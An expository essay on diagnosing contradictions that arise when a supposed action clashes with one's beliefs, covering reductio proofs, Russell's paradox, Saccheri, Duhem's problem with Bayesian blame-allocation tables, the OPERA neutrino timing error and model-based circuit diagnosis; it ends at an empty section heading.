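# Testing a hypothetical action against a model of the world, and diagnosing the contradictions that result

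## How supposing an action can lead to a contradiction

People often decide what to do by supposing that they take one of the available actions and working out what would follow from everything else they believe. The claim they assume is a supposition. The beliefs they reason from make up their world model, which includes laws of nature, particular facts, and beliefs about themselves, including what they are going to do. Usually the supposition fits into the world model and they get a prediction. Sometimes the two contradict each other, and they have to work out whether the action is impossible, one of their beliefs is false, or they added the supposition in the wrong way. The contradiction alone is not enough to determine which. Versions of this problem arise in the history of science, engineering, game theory, and decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose.

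### The Saturday train

A traveller planning her morning supposes that she takes the 8:15 train. She believes that the 8:15 runs only on weekdays and that today is Saturday. If she takes the train, then it runs today, so today must be a weekday. But today is Saturday, which is not a weekday. The natural conclusion from this contradiction is that she will not take the 8:15.

Then she looks up at the departure board and sees the 8:15 listed for platform 2. Her derivation is still valid, but most people in her place would now stop doubting the action and start doubting the timetable. Perhaps the operator changed it last week, or today is Friday, or nobody has updated the board. The board gives her a reason to think that the 8:15 runs today, which conflicts with her beliefs that it runs on weekdays only and that today is Saturday, even before she supposes anything about her own actions.

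If her beliefs, G, and the supposition, *a*, together yield a contradiction, then by a standard rule of logic G alone yields not-*a*. Not-*a* is therefore no stronger than G, and any doubt about G can carry over to it. Say she is 95 per cent sure of the timetable and 99 per cent sure that today is Saturday, and takes the rest for granted. She can take the train only if at least one of those two beliefs is false, so the probability that she takes it is at most 5 + 1 = 6 per cent. Even a flawless proof from these premises does not reduce that to zero. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in *Proving by Contradiction*, gives the general result that when several assumptions lead to a contradiction, the proof establishes only that they are not all true.

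Four different things could be wrong when the traveller runs into her contradiction:

- The supposition is false. There is no 8:15 today and she does not take it.
- A belief in G is false. The 8:15 now runs on Saturdays as well.
- The derivation contains a mistake. All she actually believed was that the 8:15 runs every weekday, and she inferred that it does not run on Saturdays, which does not follow.
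- G still contains something that the supposition should have replaced. She has decided to sleep in, she believes "I will be at home all morning", and she supposes that she takes the train without setting that belief aside.

A leftover belief about one's own choice is easy to overlook, because everything in G may be true and every step of logic may be sound. If she really is going to sleep in, then "I will be at home all morning" is true. But it doesn't belong in this reasoning, because she was asking what would happen if she did something else.

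Scientists face a similar choice when a prediction fails and they must decide what was wrong, and logicians have written rules for choosing which beliefs to give up. Both need more information than the contradiction alone.

Even when she is right to reject the supposition that she takes the 8:15, the contradiction proves only that she does not take it. She needs further support to conclude that she cannot or ought not to take it. "Cannot" is right if the contradiction came from beliefs that would hold whatever she chose, such as "there is no 8:15 on Saturdays". If it came from her belief that she will sleep in, she can conclude only that she will not take it, though the train may be available. To conclude that she ought not to take it, she would have to compare taking it with her other options, which the contradiction does not do.

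An unwelcome result is not in itself a contradiction. Suppose the 8:15 does run, but would get the traveller to a funeral an hour late. That is a good reason to catch an earlier train, but arriving late is not contradictory. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductio ad Absurdum*, Nicholas Rescher distinguishes three kinds of consequence that people use to refute a claim: a self-contradiction, a falsehood, and something merely implausible or anomalous. Logicians and mathematicians generally have the self-contradiction in mind. The traveller can confuse an unwelcome result with a contradiction if she writes a wish into her world model as though it were a belief. If G contains "I will be at the funeral on time", which is only a plan she would like to keep, then taking the 8:15 contradicts G, and she can "prove" that she does not take it.

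### When the supposition falls and when the theory falls

A *reductio ad absurdum*, or reductio, is an argument that rejects a supposition because it leads to a contradiction. The classic example shows that the square root of 2 is irrational, or in the Greek version, that no unit of length fits a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal of a square. Rescher's entry in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this proof. Let the side be *s* and the diagonal *d*. By Pythagoras' theorem, *d*² = 2*s*². Suppose that some unit fits *n* times into the diagonal and *m* times into the side, where *n* and *m* are whole numbers with no common divisor greater than 1. Then *n*² = 2*m*², so *n*² is even. Only even numbers have even squares, so *n* is even. Let *n* = 2*k*. Then 4*k*² = 2*m*², or *m*² = 2*k*², so *m* is even by the same reasoning. Both numbers are therefore divisible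 by 2, which contradicts the assumption that they have no common divisor greater than 1.

Here the supposition is plainly the thing to give up, because the other premises, Pythagoras' theorem and some facts about even numbers, have proofs of their own. The condition that *n* and *m* share no divisor isn't to blame, because anyone who starts with a common divisor can absorb it into the unit. Rescher describes the general pattern as an assumption plus "preestablished facts" leading to a contradiction. I think the contradiction refutes the assumption only because those facts are already established. The traveller's belief about the timetable never was established in this way.

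In Gottlob Frege's case, by contrast, the theory was at fault. Frege, a German logician, was trying to derive arithmetic from logic alone, and one of his axioms was Basic Law V. Roughly, it states that two concepts have the same extension (the class of things that fall under them) exactly when the same things fall under both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russell's Paradox* shows that this law entails that every concept has a corresponding class. In June 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to Frege about the class of all classes that are not members of themselves. Call it R, and suppose that R is a member of itself. Every member of R is a class that is not a member of itself, so R is not a member of itself. This is an ordinary reductio, and we reject the supposition. But if R is not a member of itself, it meets the condition for membership, so it is a member. Since the supposition and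 its denial both lead to a contradiction, the fault must be in the theory. The traveller was in the same position once she had seen the departure board.

The same reasoning can be harmless. Imagine a village barber who shaves all and only the villagers who do not shave themselves. If he shaves himself, then he does not, and if he does not, then he does. We can conclude that there is no such barber, because no law requires that there be one. Frege could not dismiss R in the same way, because his Law V required it to exist. He replied to Russell that Law V was false, and he hurriedly added an appendix to the second volume of his book, which was already in press. *What did Frege take Russell to have proved?* (2019) describes the contradiction as a symptom for which Frege still had to find the cause and a treatment.

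Frege was right that Law V caused the contradiction, but his attempt to repair it failed. He tried to restrict the law so that comparing two extensions ignores whether they contain themselves. Later logicians found that he could have dropped the law and kept much of the rest of his system. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, his derivation of arithmetic still works from a different axiom, which states that two concepts have the same number of instances exactly when their instances can be paired one to one.

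Mathematicians of the period also disagreed about what a contradiction refuted. In 1897 Cesare Burali-Forti considered the set of all ordinals, the numbers that mark positions in a possibly infinite ordering. That set would have an ordinal of its own, which would have to belong to the set and also be greater than everything in it. Burali-Forti, who had misunderstood one of Georg Cantor's definitions, concluded that two ordinals can be unequal without either being greater. Cantor knew the same argument but concluded that there are too many ordinals to form a set.

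Girolamo Saccheri, an Italian Jesuit, made a different kind of mistake in 1733. He tried to prove Euclid's parallel postulate by supposing it false and looking for a contradiction. The postulate says that if a line crosses two others and the interior angles on one side add up to less than two right angles, the two lines eventually meet on that side. D. J. Struik describes Saccheri's construction in *Saccheri, (Giovanni) Girolamo* (Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography, 2008). Saccheri drew a base line, raised two equal perpendiculars from its ends, and joined their tops. Without the postulate, one can show that the two top angles are equal but not that they are right angles, so there are three hypotheses to consider: the angles are right, obtuse or acute.

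Saccheri showed that the obtuse hypothesis implies the parallel postulate, which implies the right-angle hypothesis, contradicting the obtuse hypothesis. The contradiction was real, but it depended on Euclid's assumption that straight lines have no maximum length. Geometers who drop that assumption can keep the obtuse angles, which gives elliptic geometry.

The acute hypothesis gave Saccheri far more trouble. It led to straight lines that approach each other forever without meeting. He declared this repugnant to the nature of the straight line and took it as proof of the postulate, but he was objecting only to its strangeness. He had found no contradiction because there was none, and MacTutor, an online history of mathematics, notes that his results are now theorems of hyperbolic geometry. Vincenzo De Risi, in his introduction to Saccheri's *Euclid Vindicated from Every Blemish* (2014), writes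 that thinkers in antiquity had already noticed that such lines were possible and had instead treated this as a reason to doubt the postulate.

Johann Heinrich Lambert used the same strategy in 1766 to look for a contradiction and also failed to find one, as Papadopoulos and Théret (2026) recount in *Johann Heinrich Lambert's memoir Theorie der Parallellinien*. Mathematicians began to accept the new geometry only around 1868, when it became clear that nobody could deduce the postulate from Euclid's other assumptions.

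### What follows from a supposition one believes to be false

Saccheri supposed something in order to refute it, whereas the traveller usually supposes that she takes the 8:15 because she wants to know when she would arrive. Rescher calls the corresponding reasoning about impossible things *per impossibile*, as in "if there were only finitely many primes, there would be a largest one". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it starts from the same clash between a supposition and known facts as a reductio does, and differs only in the reasoner's aim. Elementary logic is a poor tool for the traveller's aim.

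In elementary logic, "if *a* then *b*" is the material conditional, which is false only when *a* is true and *b* is false. It is therefore true whenever *a* is false, and logicians call it vacuously true in that case. If the traveller does not take the 8:15, then "if I take the 8:15, I arrive at nine", "if I take the 8:15, I arrive at midnight" and "if I take the 8:15, the Moon falls into the sea" are all true. If her beliefs entail that she does not take the train, she can prove all three.

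Suppose a traveller adds "I take this train" to her beliefs and derives both "the train runs today" and "the train does not run today". Reasoning on from this contradiction gets her no further, because in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, a principle logicians call explosion. From the first sentence she may infer "the train runs today or I arrive at midnight", because an "or" statement is true if either half is. The second sentence rules out the first half, so she concludes that she arrives at midnight. She could derive any other sentence the same way. If she ranked trains by what she could prove about taking them, the ranking would depend on which proofs she happened to find.

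Probability might seem gentler, since it lets her be unsure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives the usual definition of the probability of B on condition that A is true:

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

If she is certain that she will not take the 8:15, then P(A) is zero. P(A and B) cannot be larger than P(A), so it is zero too, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. The material conditional gave her too many answers about the 8:15, but the ratio is undefined, because every number *q* satisfies *q* × 0 = 0.

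If she allows a small probability that she takes the 8:15, probabilities conditional on taking it are defined again, though they may not answer the question she was asking. Suppose there is a 0.9 per cent chance that the operator has changed the timetable and she takes the train, and a 0.1 per cent chance that she has mistaken the day and takes it. If those are the only ways it could happen, P(A), the probability that she takes the train, is 1 per cent. Given that she takes it, the probability that the operator has changed the timetable is then 0.9 / 1, or 90 per cent. This is sound reasoning about what her being on the train would indicate, but it would be odd to conclude that she can change the timetable by deciding to travel.

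### "If he didn't" and "if he hadn't"

English marks a related difference in its conditionals, and philosophers usually illustrate it with the assassination of President Kennedy:

- If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did.
- If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have.

Anyone who knows that Kennedy was murdered should accept the "didn't" sentence, because if Oswald did not shoot him, someone else did. The "hadn't" sentence is far more doubtful. A person who thinks that Oswald acted alone and that no second gunman was waiting will reject it and say that Kennedy would have left Dallas alive.

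The two sentences call for different ways of supposing. With "didn't", we treat the supposition as news about the actual world, so we keep the evidence that the president was murdered and change our account of how it happened. With "hadn't", we go back to shortly before the shooting, remove Oswald's act, and ask how things would have gone from there. We don't hold the murder fixed, because it resulted from that act. Philosophers call the "didn't" form indicative and the "hadn't" form subjunctive or counterfactual.

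The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out another difference, which matters to anyone who already believes she will not do something. Speakers can deny something and then suppose it, as long as they use the subjunctive. "Bob never danced. If Bob had danced, Leland would have danced" is fine, but "Bob never danced. If Bob danced, Leland danced" sounds wrong.

The traveller can suppose in either way. In the indicative, she says, "If I took the 8:15 this Saturday, the timetable was wrong." She accepts the journey as a fact, remains confident that the day is Saturday, and gives up the timetable. In the subjunctive, she keeps the timetable and changes only what she does. She then can't suppose that she takes the 8:15, because the timetable has no 8:15 that day. She can suppose that she walks to the platform at 8:15, in which case she would find no train.

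## The Moon's acceleration and the early neutrinos: dividing blame after a failed prediction

Suppose the traveller actually walks to the platform at 8:15, expecting no train, and finds one there. She can't resolve this contradiction by rejecting a supposition, because she can see the train. At least one of the beliefs that led her to expect an empty platform is false, and she has to work out which. Scientists have the same task whenever an observation contradicts a prediction.

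### Duhem's problem

Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher, set out the problem for physics in 1904–05. *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis* (Gillies 1995) illustrates it with Newton's theory, which consists of three laws of motion and the law of gravity. Astronomers cannot use these four laws alone to predict where a planet will be tonight. They also have to assume, among other things, that only gravity acts on the planets and that the Sun is far heavier than they are. Such beliefs, which scientists need for a prediction but are not trying to test, are called auxiliary assumptions. Call the theory T and the auxiliary assumptions A. If T and A together entail that a planet will be in one place, and astronomers see it in another, they can again deduce only that T and A are not both true.

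Duhem concluded that no experiment can strictly decide between two theories. In his day, the standard example of an experiment that supposedly had done so was Léon Foucault's measurement of the speed of light in water. The theory that light consists of particles predicted that it would travel faster in water than in air, the wave theory predicted that it would travel slower, and Foucault found that it travelled slower. But the particle theory's prediction also depended on many auxiliary assumptions, and its defenders could have changed one of those. Jean-Baptiste Biot had defended the theory this way for years, but he gave up after Foucault's experiment. Duhem commented that logic did not force Biot to give up, but that he would have lacked "good sense" if he had held out any longer.

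Good sense is not a very precise guide, and Duhem's own was fallible. Gillies recounts that Duhem dismissed Einstein's theory of relativity as an aberration of the German mind in a 1915 wartime booklet.

In 1951 the American philosopher W. V. Quine extended Duhem's point from physics to everything we believe. He held that our beliefs face observation "as a corporate body" (quoted in Gershman, 2019), and that we could in principle revise even logic and mathematics. Writers often treat the two views as one, the Duhem–Quine thesis. It helps to distinguish the modest claim that we cannot identify the false belief by logic alone, which hardly anyone denies, from the ambitious claim that we cannot identify it by any other means either.

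### Neptune and Vulcan

In the 1840s Uranus, then the most distant known planet, was straying from the orbit astronomers had calculated for it. John Couch Adams in England and Urbain Le Verrier in France kept Newton's theory and gave up the assumption that astronomers knew all the planets. Each calculated the mass and position an unknown planet would need to pull Uranus off course. In September 1846 observers found Neptune 52 minutes of arc, just under one degree, from the predicted position.

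Mercury's orbit also didn't fit Newton's theory. Its perihelion, the point nearest the Sun, shifts a little with each circuit, and it was shifting slightly faster than the theory allowed. Le Verrier again proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, this time between Mercury and the Sun, but nobody could find it. In 1898 Simon Newcomb put the unexplained shift at 41.24 seconds of arc per century, give or take 2.09, which is less than an eightieth of a degree. Einstein's general theory of relativity, which he proposed in 1915 to replace Newton's, gave 42.89 seconds, within Newcomb's margin.

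Gillies stresses that the anomalies in the orbits of Uranus and Mercury looked alike beforehand. A small discrepancy like Mercury's would have seemed the natural place to adjust an auxiliary assumption. Le Verrier was reasonable both times. We can't fault him for adding a planet merely to rescue a theory, since he and Adams found Neptune the same way, and Gershman uses Neptune as an example of a rescue that led to a discovery. Other people could look for both planets without first settling whether Newton was right, and they saw Neptune but not Vulcan.

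Even the failed search for Vulcan did not show that Newton's theory was false. Astronomers could still have blamed another auxiliary assumption, such as the shape of the Sun or the absence of diffuse matter near it. They gave up the theory once they had a better one that accounted for the whole shift.

### The Moon's acceleration

Over the centuries the Moon appears to have sped up very slightly in its orbit, an effect called secular acceleration. In the late eighteenth century Pierre-Simon Laplace derived this effect from Newton's theory, and his contemporaries celebrated the result as a triumph. In the 1850s Adams, who had predicted Neptune, found a mistake in Laplace's mathematics, and the corrected calculation accounted for only about half of the acceleration. Astronomers kept Newton's theory and came to blame an assumption that few of them had thought about before, that the Earth rotates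 at a steady rate.

Astronomers used the Earth's rotation as their clock. If the tides' friction against the sea floor slows that rotation, each day lasts a little longer, so the Moon travels further in a day and seems to have accelerated.

Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, defends the astronomers as rational, not just loyal to Newton, with a calculation he first published in 1979. His Bayesian approach treats degrees of belief as probabilities and revises them by the rule for conditional probability. Let T be the relevant part of Newtonian theory, and let A be the assumption that tidal friction and similar influences are too weak to matter. Dorling guesses that a typical astronomer of the time would have given T a probability of 0.9 and A a probability of 0.6. He assumes that T and A are independent, so the probability that both are true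 is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and he calculates the probabilities of the other three combinations in the same way.

He then needs the probability of the observed acceleration under each combination, which statisticians call its likelihood.

- If T and A are both true, the likelihood is 0, because together they rule the observation out.
- If A is false, some poorly understood influence is at work. Dorling gives it a 1 in 20 chance, or 0.05, of having the right direction and about the right size. He uses the same figure whether or not T is true.
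- If T is false and A is true, some rival to Newton's theory has to produce the acceleration unaided. Most of the serious rivals could not do so any better than Newton's theory could. Dorling allows 1 chance in 50 that the true rival produces an effect of this kind, and again 1 in 20 that the size is right, which makes 0.001.

Multiplying each prior probability by its likelihood, and then dividing by the total, gives the new probabilities:

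| Combination | Before | Likelihood | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T and A | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T, not A | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.018 | 0.897 |
| A, not T | 0.06 | 0.001 | 0.00006 | 0.003 |
| Neither | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.100 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.02006 | 1 |

Adding the two rows in which T is true gives 0.897, so confidence in Newton's theory has barely moved from 0.9. Adding the two rows in which A is true gives 0.003, down from 0.6. Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, gets the same results from the same numbers but rejects Dorling's conclusion.

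The astronomers also turned out to be right about the Earth. Tides do slow its rotation.

The same inputs explain why Laplace's apparent success had seemed so important. If T and A had entailed the observed acceleration, the likelihood in the top row would have been 1 instead of 0. *The Duhem Problem* (2018) reports that the probability of T would then have risen to 0.996 and that of A to 0.964. This success would have cut the probability that Newton's theory is false from 0.100 to about 0.004, whereas the failure raises it only to 0.103. A theory in this position could therefore fail many such tests, pass one occasionally, and still gain credibility on average.

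### What the verdict depends on

Dorling found that T's higher prior probability was mostly not the reason it escaped blame, though he had at first thought it was. When he reversed the priors, giving T 0.6 and A 0.9, the observation lowered T only to 0.56 but A to 0.067. When he made A, the auxiliary assumption, almost certain at 0.99 and gave T 0.9, A still fell to 0.165, while T fell only to 0.75.

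The precision of the measurement makes no difference either. The factor of 1 in 20 appears in every likelihood except the one that is zero, so it cancels when we divide by the total.

The division of blame depends on the 1 in 50, which represents how well the rivals to Newton's theory could explain the result without giving up A. If every rival could account for the acceleration as well as tidal friction does, the third likelihood would be 0.05 instead of 0.001. With everything else unchanged, the products would become 0, 0.018, 0.003 and 0.002, which add up to 0.023. T would then fall to 0.78, and A to 0.13. If the rivals entailed the observed value, the likelihood would be 1, T would fall to 0.225 and A would rise to 0.75, so the astronomer would now blame Newton's theory.

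Something similar happened with Mercury. Before 1915 no serious rival to Newton's theory accounted for the observed shift in Mercury's orbit, so a calculation like Dorling's would have supported keeping the theory and continuing to look for a faulty auxiliary assumption. Once general relativity was available, the same shift became strong evidence against Newton's theory. The earlier verdict was wrong, though it was reasonable given the theories that people had thought of.

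Dorling is aware of the restriction. He thinks scientists may dismiss a failed prediction only if the theory was already much more likely true than false and no plausible rival readily explains the result. He argues that they can't justifiably do this in much of social science. For example, Karl Marx predicted that workers' living standards under capitalism would decline in the long run. They rose, as one would expect from nearly every rival theory, so Marx's followers could not fairly blame the failure on a minor assumption.

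Dorling's target was Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who held that scientists protect the "hard core" of a research programme by changing the assumptions around it. Dorling wanted to show that this is rational only in some circumstances. Hartmann (2024), who is generally sympathetic to Bayesian methods, doubts that Lakatos would have been impressed.

### Strevens's alternative

The philosopher Michael Strevens objected in 2001 that this solution begs the question. Someone who thinks there is no principled way to divide the blame is unlikely to grant that there is a principled reason to write 0.001 in the third row, and the solution depends mostly on that entry.

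Strevens therefore tried to isolate what the failed prediction shows simply by being a failure, namely that T and A are not both true. If T and A are independent, the probability of T given only that information is:

P(T | not both) = P(T) × (1 − P(A)) / (1 − P(T) × P(A))

For the Moon this is 0.9 × 0.4 / 0.46, or 0.78. Swapping T and A in the formula gives 0.6 × 0.1 / 0.46, or 0.13, for the auxiliary assumption. Nobody has to estimate a likelihood. On this formula, whichever of the two was more probable beforehand always loses less probability. Dorling explicitly denies this as a general rule, and the two methods can give opposite verdicts:

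| Before: T, A | After, by Dorling's method | After, by Strevens's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.6 | 0.90, 0.003 | 0.78, 0.13 |
| 0.6, 0.9 | 0.56, 0.07 | 0.13, 0.78 |
| 0.9, 0.99 | 0.75, 0.17 | 0.08, 0.91 |

In the bottom row, an astronomer who follows Dorling keeps Newton's theory and starts to suspect that tides explain the failed prediction, while one who follows Strevens almost abandons the theory.

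Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman replied in 2005 that Strevens had oversimplified the problem, because his formula rests on a much stronger assumption than it seems to. For the Moon, for example, his formula gives 0.78 and 0.13, the same answers we got above by raising the third likelihood to 0.05. They match because the formula is right if the observation is equally probable under each of the three remaining combinations. The observation then carries no information beyond the fact that T and A are not both true. But Dorling thinks one of those combinations made the observation fifty times less probable than the others did. An astronomer who knew that and used Strevens's formula would be ignoring evidence.

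*The Quine-Duhem Thesis*, which compares the two models, also favours Dorling's. That seems right when scientists have some idea what the rival theories predict. When they have none, Strevens's formula is a sensible default but not a neutral one, because treating the likelihoods as equal is itself a judgement about them. Someone who doubts that there is a principled way to divide the blame could reject that judgement too.

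### Testing the auxiliary assumption by itself

Mayo objects to Dorling's whole approach. She compares his calculation to a homework problem in which the student already knows which hypothesis the scientists blamed and has to find probabilities that produce that answer. If the probabilities for T and A were swapped, the same theorem would lead to blaming Newton's theory instead. Duhem's problem therefore remains, as the problem of justifying the probabilities. She is particularly doubtful about giving T a prior of 0.9, because this leaves only 0.1 for all other possible theories combined, including those nobody has thought of yet. Wesley Salmon, whom she quotes, considered it hopeless to estimate how probable an observation is if T is false, because that would require predicting the future course of science.

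The history of chemistry gives her objection some support. In 1815 William Prout proposed that all atomic weights are whole multiples of the weight of hydrogen. Chlorine should then have weighed 36, but chemists measured 35.83, and Prout and his supporters blamed the measurements. Colin Howson and Peter Urbach, two prominent Bayesians, defended that response with a calculation much like Dorling's, which *The Duhem Problem* describes. They gave Prout's hypothesis a prior of 0.9 and the accuracy of the measurements a prior of 0.6. The mismatch lowered the probability of the hypothesis only to 0.878, but lowered the probability that the measurements were accurate to 0.073. But Prout was wrong, because chlorine is a mixture of lighter and heavier atoms and has a fractional atomic weight. The prior of 0.9 was also questionable at the time, since chemists on the Continent had always been sceptical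 of the hypothesis.

A Bayesian can answer that rational people sometimes reach false conclusions, and that these chemists reasoned well from what they believed. This is a fair defence of the chemists, but it would not have helped anyone trying to determine the atomic weight of chlorine.

Mayo also thinks the evidence did not justify Dorling's result of 0.003 for A. On her reading, the corrected lunar theory left astronomers unable to rule out tidal friction as the cause of the discrepancy, but did not give them good reason to think it was the cause. They had no strong evidence for A, so they were right not to condemn Newton, but they had not yet shown that A was false. To show that, they needed evidence about the Earth's rotation that was independent of the discrepancy, and no clock of the 1850s was steady enough to provide it.

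She proposes testing auxiliary assumptions separately, without relying on anyone's opinion of the theory. Astronomers did this after measuring how far the Sun's gravity bent starlight during the solar eclipse of 1919. One set of results disagreed with Einstein's prediction. Arthur Eddington argued that a mirror in the instrument had distorted the images, and his opponents were suspicious because he believed in the theory. The argument that counted was a technical analysis of the data, which implicated the mirror without relying on Eddington's belief. *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010) defends a similar position within Karl Popper's philosophy of science. It argues that an auxiliary assumption can have its own record of passed and failed tests, which scientists can consult when a prediction fails.

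### The early neutrinos

In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration announced a result that seemed to contradict special relativity. It had timed neutrinos, particles that pass through rock almost undisturbed, over the 730 kilometres from CERN, near Geneva, to the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy. The neutrinos appeared to arrive about 60 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) before light would have. The trip takes about 2.4 thousandths of a second, so they seemed to travel faster than light by about one part in 40,000.

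Most physicists suspected an error in the measurement. A calculation like Dorling's would have led to the same conclusion, because so much evidence supported relativity. But trusting the measurement meant accepting a long list of assumptions about the distance, the clocks, the cables and when the neutrinos set off. A low probability that all of them were true is not enough to identify which one to check.

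The physicists checked their assumptions one by one. The original beam came in pulses lasting about 10 microseconds, far longer than the neutrinos' apparent lead, so they had to estimate statistically when the neutrinos had left. CERN then sent pulses only a few nanoseconds long. The neutrinos still seemed early, which ruled out the statistical estimate as the cause. Next the collaboration found a bad connection in the fibre-optic cable that carried the GPS time signal to the experiment's main clock. The signal reached the clock late, so the clock was behind and recorded too early a time for each arrival. A second fault, in an oscillator, had the opposite effect.

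Physicists still had to check whether the loose cable had caused the 60-nanosecond error. They looked at muons, particles from cosmic rays, some of which had passed through both OPERA and a neighbouring detector called LVD. Comparing the two detectors' records, they found that OPERA's timing had been off by about 73 nanoseconds from 2008 until late 2011. In March 2012 ICARUS, another experiment at Gran Sasso, reported that neutrinos from the same beam had arrived when light would have.

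Physicists could interpret the muon data without deciding how probable relativity was. Even a physicist who hoped that Einstein was wrong would have had to accept the same timing error. The ICARUS measurement also helped, by testing relativity again without relying on OPERA's clock. A Bayesian can include all of this as further evidence about A, so the case does not refute Dorling. But it does support Mayo's claim that scientists often settle these questions by investigating further, without needing to agree on the priors.

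### Does holism leave theories undetermined?

Duhem's problem is what to give up when a prediction fails. Some philosophers have drawn a broader conclusion from holism, the view that scientists can only test hypotheses in groups. If a successful prediction supports only the group as a whole, and a different group would have led to the same prediction, then perhaps we can never tell from the evidence which theory to believe. They call this the underdetermination of theory by evidence. Duhem and Quine both connected it with holism, but neither explained the connection clearly.

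*Rethinking Holism and Underdetermination* (Boge, 2025) tries to make holism precise, in a version that applies within a single theory. Maxwell's equations, for example, commit physicists to claims about how electric currents and fields are related and about what they are, and Boge argues that evidence can support such claims only by supporting the theory as a whole. A theory can never be more probable than something it entails. If it entails a claim with a probability of 0.3, and the evidence doesn't raise that probability, then the theory's probability stays at or below 0.3 however many predictions come out right.

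Boge thinks the theory's success also raises the probability of the claim only if the evidence supports the theory better than any rival that lacks the claim. He argues from historical cases that the evidence typically supports some such rival at least equally well. If he is right, evidence seldom makes a substantial theory more credible than its least credible part was to begin with.

Holism alone does not imply this. Boge also needs the premise that equally good rivals are typically available, which is already a form of underdetermination and is the easiest premise to doubt. Newton's theory of gravity had an unconceived rival in 1846, but that gave nobody a comparable reason to doubt that Neptune was there.

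Mayo's remedy is of little use against this argument. Physicists could check OPERA's cable without assuming anything about relativity, but on Boge's view they cannot separate one claim from the rest of Maxwell's equations and test it alone. Boge also considers a reply from philosophers who believe only the parts of a theory that later theories have kept. They can say that a claim that has survived several changes of theory has more support than any one of those theories. Boge answers that a claim's survival is a fact about the history of physics, not an observation of currents or fields, and that it is controversial whether such facts count as evidence at all.

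## A faulty circuit: computing which assumptions could be wrong

The OPERA physicists had to list the possible errors by hand. In the 1980s, computer scientists were writing programs that did this for faulty machines, mainly electronic circuits. In this approach, called model-based diagnosis, an engineer gives the program a description of the circuit and some measurements, and the program works out which combinations of broken components would explain those measurements. Two papers from 1987 set out the theory. Reiter's *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* gives a general account, and de Kleer and Williams's *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* describes a working program, the General Diagnostic Engine.

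De Kleer and Williams point out that scientists could use the same method with the opposite presumption. An engineer presumes that the design is correct, so any mismatch with the measurements means that a part is broken. A scientist would instead take the mismatch to mean that the theory needs changing. The user has to choose between these presumptions beforehand, because the choice is not part of the calculation.

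### Conflict sets and diagnoses

The standard example is a circuit with three multipliers (M1, M2 and M3) and two adders (A1 and A2). M1 multiplies 3 by 2, and M2 and M3 each multiply 2 by 3. Their results are X, Y and Z, respectively. A1 adds X and Y to give the first output, and A2 adds Y and Z to give the second. Both outputs should be 12, but an engineer measures 10 at the first and 12 at the second.

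The program starts by assuming that every component works. If M1 and M2 work, X and Y are both 6, and if A1 also works, the first output is 12. The observed output is 10, so M1, M2 and A1 cannot all be working. This makes {M1, M2, A1} a conflict set, which is a set of assumptions that cannot all be true given the observations.

The second output is 12, as predicted, but it leads to another conflict. If M1 works, X is 6. If A1 works too, Y must be 4, because the first output is 10. If M3 works, Z is 6, and if A2 works, the second output should be 4 + 6 = 10. It is 12, so {M1, M3, A1, A2} is also a conflict set. M2 is not in it, because the program worked out Y by reasoning backwards through the adder A1, from the first output, instead of from M2.

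A diagnosis is a set of components that could all be broken, with everything else working, given the measurements. Each conflict set contains at least one broken component, so a diagnosis must include a member of every conflict set. M1 belongs to both sets, and so does A1, so either could be the only fault. M2 belongs only to the first, so it needs a partner from the second, either M3 or A2. There are therefore four minimal diagnoses, meaning that none of them still works as a diagnosis if we remove a component:

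- {M1}: M1 multiplies 3 by 2 and gets 4.
- {A1}: A1 adds 6 and 6 and gets 10.
- {M2, M3}: M2 gives 4 and M3 gives 8, so the outputs are 10 and 12.
- {M2, A2}: M2 gives 4, and A2 adds 4 and 6 and gets 12.

More components could be broken as well, such as M3 along with M1. The five components have 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations of failures, including the one in which nothing is broken, and the two conflict sets rule out only five of these. Each of the other 27 contains at least one of the four minimal diagnoses, so the program only has to store those four.

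Duhem's modest claim holds for this circuit, since we cannot choose among the four by logic alone. But logic does narrow the possibilities. After the first contradiction, M2 could have been the only broken component, and the second rules that out.

*Issues in Model Based Troubleshooting* (Hamscher and Davis, 1987) describes another way to test a single suspect, called constraint suspension. The program drops the assumption that the component works, keeps the other assumptions, and checks whether the contradiction goes away. If it drops the assumption about M2, it still derives a contradictory value of 10 for the second output, so M2 can't be the only fault. If it drops the assumption about M1, the contradiction disappears, and the program can also infer that M1 must be giving 4.

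### Keeping track of what each prediction depends on

To find the conflict sets, the program has to know which assumptions it used in each derivation. The General Diagnostic Engine records them in an assumption-based truth maintenance system. This is a database that stores every derived value together with the smallest sets of assumptions that are enough to derive it. After the two measurements, it contains these entries for X, Y and Z:

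| Value | Follows if these components work |
|---|---|
| X = 6 | M1 |
| X = 4 | M2 and A1, or M3, A1 and A2 |
| Y = 6 | M2, or M3 and A2 |
| Y = 4 | M1 and A1 |
| Z = 6 | M3, or M2 and A2 |
| Z = 8 | M1, A1 and A2 |

The database can contain both X = 6 and X = 4 because each value depends on its own assumptions. When the program derives a contradiction from a set of assumptions, it records that set as a conflict set and stops reasoning from it or any larger set containing it. This prevents explosion, by which the traveller could "prove" that she would arrive at midnight.

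With these records, the program never has to repeat an inference, and when the engineer makes another measurement, it adds only what is new. It can also work out in advance what each possible result would imply. If X were 4, M1 would have to be broken. If X were 6, the two sets listed beside X = 4 would become conflict sets, and M1 would no longer be a minimal diagnosis.

### Choosing the next measurement

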